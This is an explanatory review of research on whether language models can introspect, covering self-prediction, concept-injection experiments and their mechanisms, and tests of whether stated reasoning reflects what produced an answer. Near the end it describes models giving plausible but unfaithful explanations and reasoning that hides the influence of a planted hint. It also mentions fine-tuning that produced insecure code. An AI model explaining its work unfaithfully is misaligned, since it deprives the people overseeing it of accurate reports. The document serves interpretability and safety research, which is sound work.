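When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. They presented the exchanges as illustrations and didn't measure how often the model was right.

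Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. Their reports followed the style of the sentence, which the request had largely determined.

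In a second study, each model judged its own sentences and those of the other three. Models were no more accurate on their own sentences than on the others', and did no better than chance on either. They therefore lacked even the modest ability that Comșa and Shanahan had described, at least when the style of the sentence was misleading.

But privileged access to temperature would be hard to find, because the software applies temperature after the last layer, so the setting isn't among the activations. A model could still detect it indirectly, by noticing that the software kept picking tokens the model had given a low probability. Another model would be less likely to notice, because it would assign different probabilities. Nothing in the results suggests that the models detected temperature this way.

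### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder and colleagues asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might continue the words "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second character of its continuation would be, and the correct answer is "i". They also ask whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

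Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as a strategy of always giving the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen during fine-tuning. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

This improvement could come from learning general facts about how GPT-4o behaves, which an outside observer could learn too. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, to predict its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number and mix of examples. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. Other pairs of models gave similar results, and the researchers ruled out a shortage of training examples as the reason the observing model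 did worse.

After a model had learned to predict itself, they also changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers. This training contained no questions about the model's own behaviour, but the model's predictions still followed its new behaviour, which wouldn't have happened if it had only memorised facts about its old self.

The ability had clear limits. Models had trouble predicting properties of long outputs, such as stories, and sometimes of short ones too. When asked to predict the third word of its output, GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common reply. Training in self-prediction also didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

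If the models predicted themselves by silently working out their answers first, they had no need to represent their own states, so the result doesn't meet Singh's standard. It might not even meet Song and colleagues' standard, although they cite the study as evidence of privileged access. A third party who can use the model could give it the original prompt and look at the second character of the reply, which takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict it. The finding therefore mainly supports an advantage over observers who have only past examples of the model's behavior, and is weak evidence of an advantage over those who can run new ones.

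### Judgements of grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a concern about Binder's result. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict itself better for that reason alone. Similarly, a man can often predict his twin brother's choices better than a stranger can, even though he has no access to his brother's mind. Song and colleagues therefore compared models with others that were nearly identical to them.

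They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

*direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)*

For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible replies. If a model can access its own probabilities when it answers, its replies should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a near-twin's. Some of the near-twins were trained the same way and differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

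The analysis used 294 pairs of sentences on which at least some of the models disagreed. A model's replies correlated only weakly with its own direct preferences, at most 0.25. They matched the preferences of very similar models about equally well, and those of unrelated models only slightly less well. After controlling for how similar two models' probabilities were, the researchers found that a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than they matched another model's.

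This shows that the models' replies didn't draw on privileged access, but the models may not have needed it. A model can answer a question about grammar from what it has read about grammar, without using its own probabilities, just as an editor can apply a rule that he breaks in conversation. In a second experiment, closer to what the models do when they write, they had to say which of two words would better continue a text. The texts were Wikipedia articles, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. In the nonsense and the random strings, neither word was correct, so a model couldn't rely on knowing the right answer. There was still no sign of a self-advantage.

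These findings conflict with Binder's less than they seem to. Binder's models also showed little self-knowledge until he and his colleagues trained them to predict their own behavior, and the grammar study didn't train its models this way. The largest of its 21 models had 405 billion weights, but all of them date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

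### Describing traits acquired in training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe new tendencies without being trained to describe themselves. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models fine-tuned to make risk-seeking decisions could describe this tendency when asked. Models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws could also report that their code was insecure.

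The question put to the model doesn't reveal the answer, so an observer would have to read the fine-tuning examples, not just the conversation, to guess it. Someone who reads a thousand decisions in favour of the gamble will conclude that whoever made them likes risk. Binder and colleagues therefore define introspection by comparison with an observer who has the model's training data. By that standard, Betley's result needn't involve privileged access.

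Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the model might arrive at its description of itself by association. Its original training text probably contained unsafe code alongside people describing such code as dangerous. Fine-tuning on the code could then also make the description more likely, without the model examining its own tendencies. Later research has found that a single pattern in the activations can capture the mechanism behind these reports, but such a pattern is compatible with either association or self-examination.

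Random preferences would be harder to report by association. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues used them in experiments where they also trained models to report what drove their choices. Unmodified models couldn't guess the preferences.

### Predicting labels from one's own activations

All these tests ask about behaviour. In *Language models are capable of metacognitive monitoring and control of their internal activations* (2025), Li Ji-An and colleagues asked models about the activations themselves. Their method has four steps:

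1. The researchers run a model on short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and save its activations at one layer.
2. They choose a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted sum of the numbers. One option is the direction that best separates descriptions of wrongdoing from the rest. Another is the direction along which the activations vary most, known as the first principal component.
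3. They calculate this sum for each description and divide the results into two groups, labelled 0 and 1.
4. In a new conversation, they show the model a list of descriptions with their labels, without explaining what the labels mean, and ask it to label another description.

The models labelled new descriptions correctly more often than chance. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the models could monitor their own activations, because the labels came from those activations.

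Singh and colleagues point out that a model might do this without monitoring anything. If the direction separates wrongdoing from innocent behaviour, the descriptions labelled 1 will mostly be of one kind or the other. The model can work out the pattern by reading the list, and so could a person who had never heard of activations.

They tested this explanation on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. For the direction based on wrongdoing, they shuffled the moral labels at random, then found the direction that best fitted the shuffled labels. The new direction still produced a label for each description, but these labels were unrelated to morality. A model that could read its activations might still have predicted them, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

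For the first principal component, a simple classifier trained on the numbers that represent each word before the model's first layer predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, given the same number of labelled examples. The classifier had information about which words a description contained, but not about how the model had processed them.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models questions with a false claim. For instance, a prompt might cite an anonymous Reddit post claiming that the guitarist Toko Yasuda plays the piano, then ask what instrument she plays. Steinmetz Yalon's group measured how strongly the true and false answers appeared in a model's activations, divided each measurement into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh's group trained a classifier that was given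 only two terms from each prompt, such as "Toko Yasuda" and "piano".

| Model and measurement | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are, since models tend to keep facts about famous people and give up facts about obscure people. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the models saw only 30. It shows that the prompts contain enough information to predict the levels, but not that the models could have extracted it from so few examples.

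Another limitation is that the shuffled labels produce an arbitrary direction, which may not correspond to anything the model represents. A model that fails to report it may still have access to states that matter more, just as a person can't report the combined activity of a thousand random neurons but may still know that she is hungry. Singh and colleagues' controls remove the evidence that these models monitored their activations, but the researchers acknowledge that a better version of the experiment could still find such evidence.

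### Raising a score without knowing what it measures

Aoki and colleagues tried to build such a version. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score that depends on it. Ji-An's group had also tested whether models could control their activations, but a model could pass that test through what it wrote, for example by writing a kind sentence when the examples called for one. Aoki's group prevented this by requiring the model to repeat the same sentence on every turn.

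At the start of a session, the researchers told the model that they would score its responses and that it should maximize the score. After each repetition, the model received only a number from 0 to 100, which a classifier calculated from its activations. In some sessions, for example, activations typical of positive sentences scored higher, and in others activations typical of negative ones did. The researchers didn't tell the model how they calculated the score, and an observer who read the whole conversation couldn't have worked out what it measured. A model would have to use information about its own activations to raise the score reliably.

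Each session had 50 turns. The researchers compared the two kinds of session in 120 settings, which combined four models, three sets of sentences, five layers and two measures of success. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of them, but always small. More than half of these 45 involved positive and negative sentiment, and 19 came from one model, Qwen3-8B.

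So many significant results are unlikely to be luck, but they may not reflect privileged access. In the sentiment sessions described most fully, the activations became more positive over time whatever the classifier rewarded, so scores would tend to rise in sessions that rewarded positivity and fall in the others. Rising scores resemble praise, which could make the activations even more positive, as encouraging words in a prompt might.

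Failure would also have been hard to interpret, because a model might have access to its activations but be unable to change them. Aoki and colleagues designed the task so that success would be evidence of privileged access, and they accept that failure doesn't rule it out.

### A more decisive test

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) treats privileged access as an open question for models without special training. It suggests testing for it by training a second model to predict the first one's responses. For a fair comparison, the second model should be as similar to the first as possible, and the fact in question should be impossible to guess from the prompt, common sense or the training data. Concept injection meets the second requirement because the added pattern appears nowhere in the text, but it tests whether a model notices a temporary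 state, not whether it knows how it makes decisions.

Researchers could instead take several copies of one model and use coin tosses to assign each copy its own preferences on fifty matters with no sensible default, such as whether to recommend a window or an aisle seat. They would create these preferences by editing the weights directly, so that there would be no training examples from which to infer them. They would then ask each copy, in a new conversation and without written reasoning, what it prefers. An unedited copy would serve as the observer, since it would have the same knowledge as an edited copy except for the results of the coin tosses.

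The observer could also see some of the edited copy's choices. Suppose that each copy follows its preferences 70 percent of the time. An observer who sees one choice on each matter will identify 70 percent of the preferences, and one who sees five and goes with the majority will identify about 84 percent. If the edited copy also reports 84 percent of its preferences correctly, its self-report is as accurate as five observations. This would measure the size of the advantage and let researchers apply the standard proposed by Song and colleagues, by comparing the compute needed for one question with that needed for five runs.

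A copy could still pass by silently rehearsing each choice, so researchers would have to examine the mechanism to look for a second-order representation. Singh and colleagues say the evidence would be stronger if the model also used the supposed representation for something else, such as hedging its answers, and if researchers could separate the representation from the cue that normally triggers it. In the test with fifty preferences, researchers could look for a part of the network that the copy needs for reporting its preferences but not for acting on them. Finding one would show that the reports involve more than rehearsing the choice, although that part might only turn a choice into words.

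## Whether a model can notice a change in its own internal state

Researchers use concept injection to test whether a model notices a temporary change in its activations. Since 2025, several groups have found that some models report such changes more accurately than chance. Researchers disagree about whether these models monitor themselves or merely react to the disturbance.

### How the experiment works

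In the experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply began. He did the same for many other words, averaged the results, and subtracted the average:

*v = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words*

The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that each is a request, and leaves a list of numbers, *v*, that is mostly about bread. The experimenter then adds this list to the model's activations at the same layer during a different conversation:

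*h′ = h + αv*

*h* is the original list of activations, *h′* is the altered one, and α is the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only three activations. If they were 4, 1 and −2 for "bread" and 1, 1 and 0 on average for other words, *v* would be 3, 0 and −2. Injecting *v* at a strength of 2 into activations of 2, 5 and 1 would change them to 8, 5 and −3. In the real experiment, the lists hold thousands of numbers, and the injection starts just before the question and continues until the model finishes its reply.

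The experimenter tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.

The last of Lindsey's four conditions for introspection requires the model to represent its own state, which is why it matters to ask whether there is a thought and not just what the model is thinking about. If an experimenter injects "love" and asks a model what is on its mind, it might begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to start, then write "love" because the injection has made that word more likely. The answer would be true, but it could be produced without anything in the model registering the thought beforehand. Injecting "love" doesn't directly make the word "yes" more likely in the same way. To answer yes on injected trials and no on others, the model needs some internal sign that something has happened. Lindsey regards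 this as indirect evidence of a representation and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 randomly chosen words, including "bread", "secrecy" and "xylophones". A reply counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, made the claim before mentioning the concept, and wrote coherently. The claim had to come first because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text, which would violate his third condition for introspection.

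Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect a thought. The 20 percent figure somewhat overstates the models' general success rate because it comes from the layer and strength that worked best. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. But a model that made no false claims in 100 trials is very unlikely to have succeeded 20 percent of the time by luck.

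The model often failed to detect the injected concept, especially when the injection was weak. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought even though the concept clearly influenced its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated its response. A model injected with "dust" claimed to see a speck of it, and stronger injections produced garbled text.

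Even when a reply is successful, researchers can check only whether the model detected the injected thought and named the concept correctly. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that the question may have prompted the model to invent such details.

Lindsey checked whether injections simply make models more likely to say yes by trying the same injections with unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. A second test addressed the possibility that a model injected with the concept of bread claims to detect a thought because this lets it bring up bread. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18 percent.

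However, this ability depends heavily on the question. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the experiment, Opus 4.1 hinted that it had noticed the injected concept in just 2 of 50 replies. Users therefore can't count on a model to report unprompted that something has disturbed its processing.

### Forced words and silent thoughts

Lindsey also looked for signs that models consult their internal states when the question isn't about injected thoughts. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, choosing an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

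Next, he injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. The model disowned the word much less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it, much as people in the choice-blindness experiment explained choices they had not made. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have the same effect. Whether the model disowned the word therefore depended on an earlier internal state and not only on the text. The model seems to compare the word with activations from before the word appeared, which Lindsey describes as checking what it had intended to say. "Intended" may be too strong, since the pattern could simply mark bread as relevant at that point.

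This effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model. Injections at the layer that had worked best for detecting thoughts did not produce it. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, which fits Anthropic's idea that such mechanisms are separate and narrow.

A third experiment tested whether models could control their internal states. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations resembled the pattern for that word. The resemblance was greater when he told them to think about the word than when he told them not to, but in both cases it was usually greater than for other words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling the models to do so. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded before the last layer, where it would have affected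 the choice of words, so the model could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to write about them.

Every model could do this, including the least capable, and it may not require introspection. Whenever a user tells a model what to write about, the model has to give more weight to some topics and less to others, and the same mechanism could respond to the instruction "think about aquariums". The experiment didn't require a model to check whether it had succeeded.

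### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Outside researchers can't inject anything into Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald repeated the main experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and counted only coherent replies.

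How often the models detected a thought depended on the layer. At the best layer, Qwen reported a thought in 53.9 percent of injected trials and Llama in 31.7 percent. Neither model reported one in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, too few to rule out occasional false alarms. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, with Qwen right in at most 13.9 percent of trials and Llama in at most 12.9 percent. Qwen's best layer for naming was far from its best layer for detection.

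When the models named a wrong concept, their most common answer was "apple", which made up 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3 percent of Llama's. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word, since the model gives it a probability of 97 percent when told only to "name a word". The other wrong answers also tended to be concrete, common and pleasant.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. The models sometimes name the right concept because the injection keeps making them more likely to talk about it. Their wrong guesses were not often near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean", as they should have been if the detection mechanism had access to the concept.

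This argument is weaker than it looks. The program that marked the replies had instructions to accept anything related to the injected concept as correct, so most near misses would never have appeared among the wrong guesses. But the generous marking makes the low scores for naming more telling, because the models were right in fewer than one trial in seven even with near misses included.

Three further experiments support their conclusion more directly. In the first, they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the injected word, so that the word was visible in the conversation. This clue helped both models name the concept more than it helped them detect an injection. In the second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but at middle and late layers it mentioned the right concept far less often. In the third, they measured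 how quickly Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 15 words for injections at an early layer and 43 at a later one, possibly because the injection needed time to steer the model away from "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald point out that a real signal followed by an invented account of it resembles Nisbett and Wilson's picture of human introspection. This pattern would also limit the ability's usefulness, since a model that detects only that something is wrong could raise an alarm but couldn't explain the problem.

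A 2026 study by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues complicates this picture. They injected a concept only into the first part of a conversation and found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights later still held information that could be used to identify the concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can persist in a model even if the detection mechanism can't access it. That is fair, but it leaves open whether other models use such information. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if Claude named the concept, and did not test whether Claude used the same mechanism to detect and name it.

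### Reports of hands and cows

Lederman and Mahowald also ran tougher checks for a bias towards answering yes. Like Lindsey, they found little sign of one on ordinary questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. But those questions look nothing like the one about injected thoughts, so they wrote more questions in the same format as that one.

In one, they told the model that the experimenter could make it feel that it had hands and would do so on half of the trials. In another, they told it that the experimenter was studying whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one of the best settings for detecting thoughts, Qwen claimed to have hands on 29 percent of trials and said yes about the cow on 16.3 percent. Without an injection, it always answered no about the cow.

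These rates are lower than Qwen's rate of reporting injected thoughts at the same layer, which averaged 53.9 percent across strengths. Some of those reports must still come from a general readiness to agree with strange claims, so the gap between the rates is better evidence of detection than the 53.9 percent.

In the hardest check, the researchers showed the model a conversation in which an experimenter asks another model about injected thoughts, then asked whether that other model had received one. The conversation did not contain the answer. But when the researchers injected a concept into the model reading it, that model often said yes. For injections at many layers, it said yes as often as it had when asked about itself, so its self-reports at those layers are not evidence of introspection.

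At other layers, mostly early ones, the models answered yes much more often about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald base their argument on these layers, which they chose after seeing the results. Choosing layers this way tends to exaggerate an advantage, but with 821 concepts the advantage is unlikely to be pure chance.

They also found signs that models had detected injections they denied noticing. They converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word to see how the model's answer developed. In the middle layers, an injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than it was without one. The last layers then reversed this, and the model answered no. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injections mostly left "yes" as likely as before or made it less likely. The models therefore seem to detect more injections than they report.

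### A default "no" that a disturbance can switch off

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B and tested it on 500 concepts. They used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate some of the model's layers, to break its activations into parts people can interpret. A transcoder uses many features to represent what a layer does, and each feature responds to something fairly specific, such as words about geology.

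They found a mechanism with two stages:

1. Soon after the injection, a very large number of features respond to the disturbance. Each responds to disturbances in its own preferred direction and becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. The researchers call these evidence carriers.
2. In later layers, a much smaller group of features, which they call gates, push the model to answer "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection. The evidence carriers suppress them, and if they suppress them enough, the model can answer "yes".

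The model reports no change in its internal state unless enough internal signals together indicate one. No single signal has to be sufficient by itself, and different changes activate different signals.

The researchers tested the account by intervening on both stages. When they injected a concept but reset the strongest gates to the levels they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the levels they have during an injection, the model falsely reported a thought up to 25.1 percent of the time. Disabling the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. Resetting the features that most directly promoted "yes" made no real difference to detection.

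The study also gives a good argument against the idea that the model detects some concepts merely because they happen to resemble a pattern for "yes". Take two concepts that the model detects well, such as bread and trees. "Bread minus trees" is the exact opposite of "trees minus bread", so if a single pattern for "yes" were responsible, at most one of these could trigger detection. Both triggered it in 23.3 percent of such pairs, which is easily explained by a mechanism that responds to disturbances in many directions.

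The ability appears in post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared after direct preference optimization but not after training on example answers. In direct preference optimization, the model receives pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. When Macar and colleagues ran versions of this stage themselves, they found that the contrast between better and worse answers was essential, while the subject of the examples hardly mattered.

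Post-training helps partly by teaching the model to say "no" reliably when nothing has been injected. If a model says "yes" at random, its answers don't show whether it has detected anything. But the gates also behaved differently after post-training. In the original model, the main gate hardly responded to the strength of the injection, so post-training seems to have built part of the mechanism as well as making the answers more reliable.

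Other post-training may hide the ability, since developers commonly train models to deny having thoughts or feelings. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern responsible for refusals from Gemma's activations, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Other researchers have raised detection rates further by training models to detect injections.

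### A second circuit, in the attention heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in September 2026 by Jiahong Zou, Xiangkun Sun and colleagues, tested whether models could locate an injected concept as well as detect it. The researchers gave models a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of those words or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". The researchers scored only the start of the answer, before the model had written anything it could use as a clue. This also meant they didn't need another model to judge the replies.

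Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. Averaged over several sets of labels, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54 percent of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44 percent and Gemma 3 12B in 66 percent. The researchers used only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so these results reflect favourable conditions. False alarms were also more common than in the other studies. Llama named a position in 37 percent of trials without an injection, and in 87 percent with one set of shuffled labels.

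A bias towards answering yes can't explain how the models find the right position. The models also did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept into the text at one position instead of injecting it, and when they injected random patterns of the same size. The models were therefore responding to an internal change that carried a concept, not just to an odd word or the size of the change.

Zou and colleagues traced the reports to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions in the text. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change. One or two heads in a later layer, which the researchers call router heads, affect which position it names. When the researchers directed the router heads' attention to a different position, the models tended to name that one. When they reset the middle-layer heads, the models were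 more likely to answer "none", even when the router heads still had the information about position.

Both studies therefore describe a gate that can block a report even when the model has the information to make one, but they differ on what the gate consists of. Macar and colleagues found that attention heads hardly mattered and that most of the computation happened in the other part of each layer, which transforms the information at a single position.

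The difference may come from the tasks. Macar and colleagues kept injecting the concept until the model answered, so the disturbance was already present at the answer. Zou and colleagues injected it at one earlier word, and only attention can carry information from there to the answer. Macar and colleagues also tested attention heads one at a time or a layer at a time, which could have missed an effect that depends on many heads in several layers. Both circuits may be right, but a single "introspection circuit" looks unlikely.

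### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections and that someone who saw only the text could not, but they question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, the model's activations are unusual on exactly the trials where the experimenter has altered them. A model that noticed only that something was odd would therefore get the same score as one that noticed that someone had altered its activations.

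To separate the two, they added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that nothing else mattered. This may put the model in an unusual state, but nobody has edited its activations directly.

When models could answer only "injected thought" or "no injected thought", they often reported an injection on these trials. Gemma 3 27B did so on 48.5 percent of them, compared with 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection and none of the trials where nothing unusual had happened.

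The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B responded in one version of this test.

| What the experimenters did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injected thought" | Model answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Pushed a concept in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

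Llama detected most of the injections but attributed them to the prompt about as often as to an injected thought. With different wording, its accuracy was near chance and it answered "injected thought" more often. Other models also failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to irregularity in general, with no special access to their own activations.

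The experiment shows that a report of an "injected thought" shouldn't be taken literally, but it is weaker evidence that models lack access to their internal states. A model could identify the manipulation by reading the prompt, without any introspection, yet Llama gave the right answer on only 28 percent of those trials, below the one-third expected from guessing. A model that can't recognise repeated orders to obsess about sushi as an attempt to manipulate it may not have understood the question. And when "injected thought" is the only way to report that something is odd, choosing it after such a prompt is not unreasonable.

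The table also doesn't quite fit a general sensitivity to irregularity, because Llama's answer was "nothing" on 22 percent of injected trials but on 55 percent of trials with a strange prompt. The general explanation could still hold if the injections were the stronger disturbance, since the experiment didn't match the two for strength.

Where the injection is made may also matter. In the main version of the test, the results for Llama 3.1 70B came from injections at layer 2 of 80, where accuracy had been highest. At that depth, the activations still mostly represent the words of the text, so an injection may be hard to distinguish from a change in the text. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two thirds of the way through the model, and Macar and colleagues injected at layer 37 of 62. Repeating the test in large models at those depths would test the original claim more fairly.

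### Anomaly detection and self-monitoring

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Lindsey himself proposed that the simplest explanation of his results was a mechanism that reacts when activations differ from those expected in the context. The two sides still disagree about whether such a mechanism counts as introspection.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh's group that a report of a change in the model's own activations can meet Lindsey's conditions for introspection. They therefore consider detecting an anomaly one way of introspecting rather than an alternative to it.

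Singh and colleagues still want evidence of a second-order representation, but they acknowledge that their three-way test can't provide it. A model might represent its own states but fail the test because it doesn't know where they came from, just as a woman can notice that she feels dizzy without knowing whether the heat or her medication caused it. Another model might pass by noticing a disturbance, finding nothing strange in the text, and inferring that the disturbance was injected.

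From what is known, the mechanism in Gemma seems to reuse features that serve other purposes. Many of the gates respond to text in which someone gives a negative answer to a question, and some of the evidence carriers respond to interjections and abrupt changes of direction in informal writing. These look like ordinary features for refusal, denial and surprise. This doesn't rule out self-monitoring, since a feature for surprise could come to respond to something unexpected in the model's own state.

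Singh and colleagues suggest testing how widely the detector responds as one way to get better evidence. If a feature represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality, including random noise, a disabled layer or activations copied from another conversation. The results so far count against a detector this general. Lindsey had to inject random patterns at much greater strength before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The models in the ten-word task couldn't locate random patterns at all.

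Researchers could also apply the group's suggestion of separating a representation from its usual trigger. To test whether the detector responds to unusually large activations, for example, they could inject patterns that leave the overall size unchanged and find ordinary texts that produce large activations without any injection. A detector of interventions should respond only to the injected patterns, while a detector of size would respond only to the texts.

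The group's most useful test is whether the model uses the signal for anything else. Researchers could ask Gemma to do a series of sums and inject a pattern that makes some of its answers wrong. If the model then became less confident in those answers or checked them again, and stopped doing so when the researchers reset the gates to their normal levels, it would be using the same signal to monitor its own work and control what it did next, in Nelson and Narens's sense of those terms. If the gates affected only what the model says when someone asks about injected thoughts, there would be little reason to call them more than a mechanism that triggers the answer "yes".

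## Whether the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer

A model could detect every pattern an experimenter injects and still be unable to tell an applicant why it rejected her. She can ask it for an explanation after it answers, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. An explanation written afterwards can't have helped produce the answer, though it may correctly describe what did. Reasoning written beforehand may or may not have influenced the answer.

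### A sum explained after the answer

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

To check this, the researchers broke the model's activations into interpretable features, much as Macar and colleagues later did with Gemma, and traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths that ran side by side:

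1. One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a total near 92.
2. The other path worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 led to a feature for a total that ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers saw no sign of the model carrying a 1.

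Researchers found the same feature for adding last digits active in quite different texts. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, for instance, it helped the model predict that the volume came out in 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the original feature was doing part of the calculation.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to calculate them internally without such a guide. The result closely resembles what Nisbett and Wilson proposed about people.

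This is one sum in one small model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are false. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and the model could in principle be using the carrying method somewhere the researchers couldn't see. The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous. A pupil may take it as a request to justify the answer, and the model's reply is a good justification.

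Still, the example supports Barez and colleagues' warning that explanations can be coherent but unfaithful. Changing 59 to 58 makes the answer 94 whether the model carries digits or combines an estimate with a last digit, so a counterfactual test can't show which method the model used.

### The planted-hint test

Researchers have studied written reasoning mostly by planting a hint in the prompt. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now chooses C, the hint presumably caused the change. The researchers count the model's reasoning as faithful if it mentions the hint, and as unfaithful if it argues for C on other grounds. They leave out questions on which the hint didn't change the answer, since there is no influence to report.

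Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they gave the models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter on the next question, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

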